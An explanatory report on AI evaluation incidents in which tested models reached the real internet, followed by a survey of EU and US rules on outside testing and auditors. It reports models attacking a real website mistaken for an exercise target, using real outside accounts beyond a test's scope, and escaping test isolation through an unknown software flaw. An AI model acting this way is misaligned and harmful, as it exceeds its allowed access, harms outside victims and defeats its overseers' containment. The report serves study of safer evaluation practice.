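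Anthropic's search had missed some records. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, the company found another set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped to expose a gap in Anthropic's own investigation before METR had read the transcripts. This incident also came from the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

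OpenAI (2026) described a similar case on 4 August. Irregular had set OpenAI's models a hacking exercise and told them that they had no internet access, but they did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) traces its customers' disclosures to one evaluation scenario and says Irregular had resolved the problem before the first disclosure. CyberScoop reported that Irregular acknowledged it had "unintentionally" made internet access available. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause did not make the cases a single incident.

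One contractor's mistake affected several leading developers. Developers that hire the same red team all benefit from its experience, but they are also exposed to the same mistakes. Two of them may believe their tests are independent when a single error could spoil both.

The UK institute's failure was of a different kind. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Sol used real outside accounts and services, but the institute found no evidence that the resulting set-up had worked. Security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the test began, and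 staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, began in OpenAI's own test environment. The models escaped from isolation by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's environment was open to the internet by mistake. Testing in-house would have avoided the misunderstanding with Irregular, but it didn't keep OpenAI's models contained.

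A commentary in SC Media argues that ordinary rules of engagement do not cover this kind of failure, because they can list the right targets and limits but still be based on the false assumption that the environment is isolated. It recommends that testers keep a dated record of each run, including the software version and the internet access that was actually available. It also recommends requiring testers to warn every client whose tests used a faulty environment, even if they discovered the fault while working for someone else. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, so victims can't be relied on to report intrusions.

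Such records would also help clients judge the test results. If a model had internet access that the testers didn't know about, it may have found help online, and its score would not measure what they intended. Someone has to check that the model is isolated before the test and watch the traffic during it. When two organisations are involved, their contract should name that person.

### What the rules ask for

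Developers have arranged most of this outside testing voluntarily, but governments have begun to ask for it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Signatories also agree to give some outside researchers free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules.

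The signatory still appoints the evaluators. The EU is stricter with its significant banks, because a public authority supervises their tests. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator may matter in practice, since few people can attack an advanced model well.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, asks for both internal safety teams and outside auditors. Reuters reported in December, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. ITPro reported that OpenAI said publicly that its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

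An auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures without red-teaming its models. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's agreements lacked this kind of check. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there changed who chose and paid them. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are meant to check those controls.
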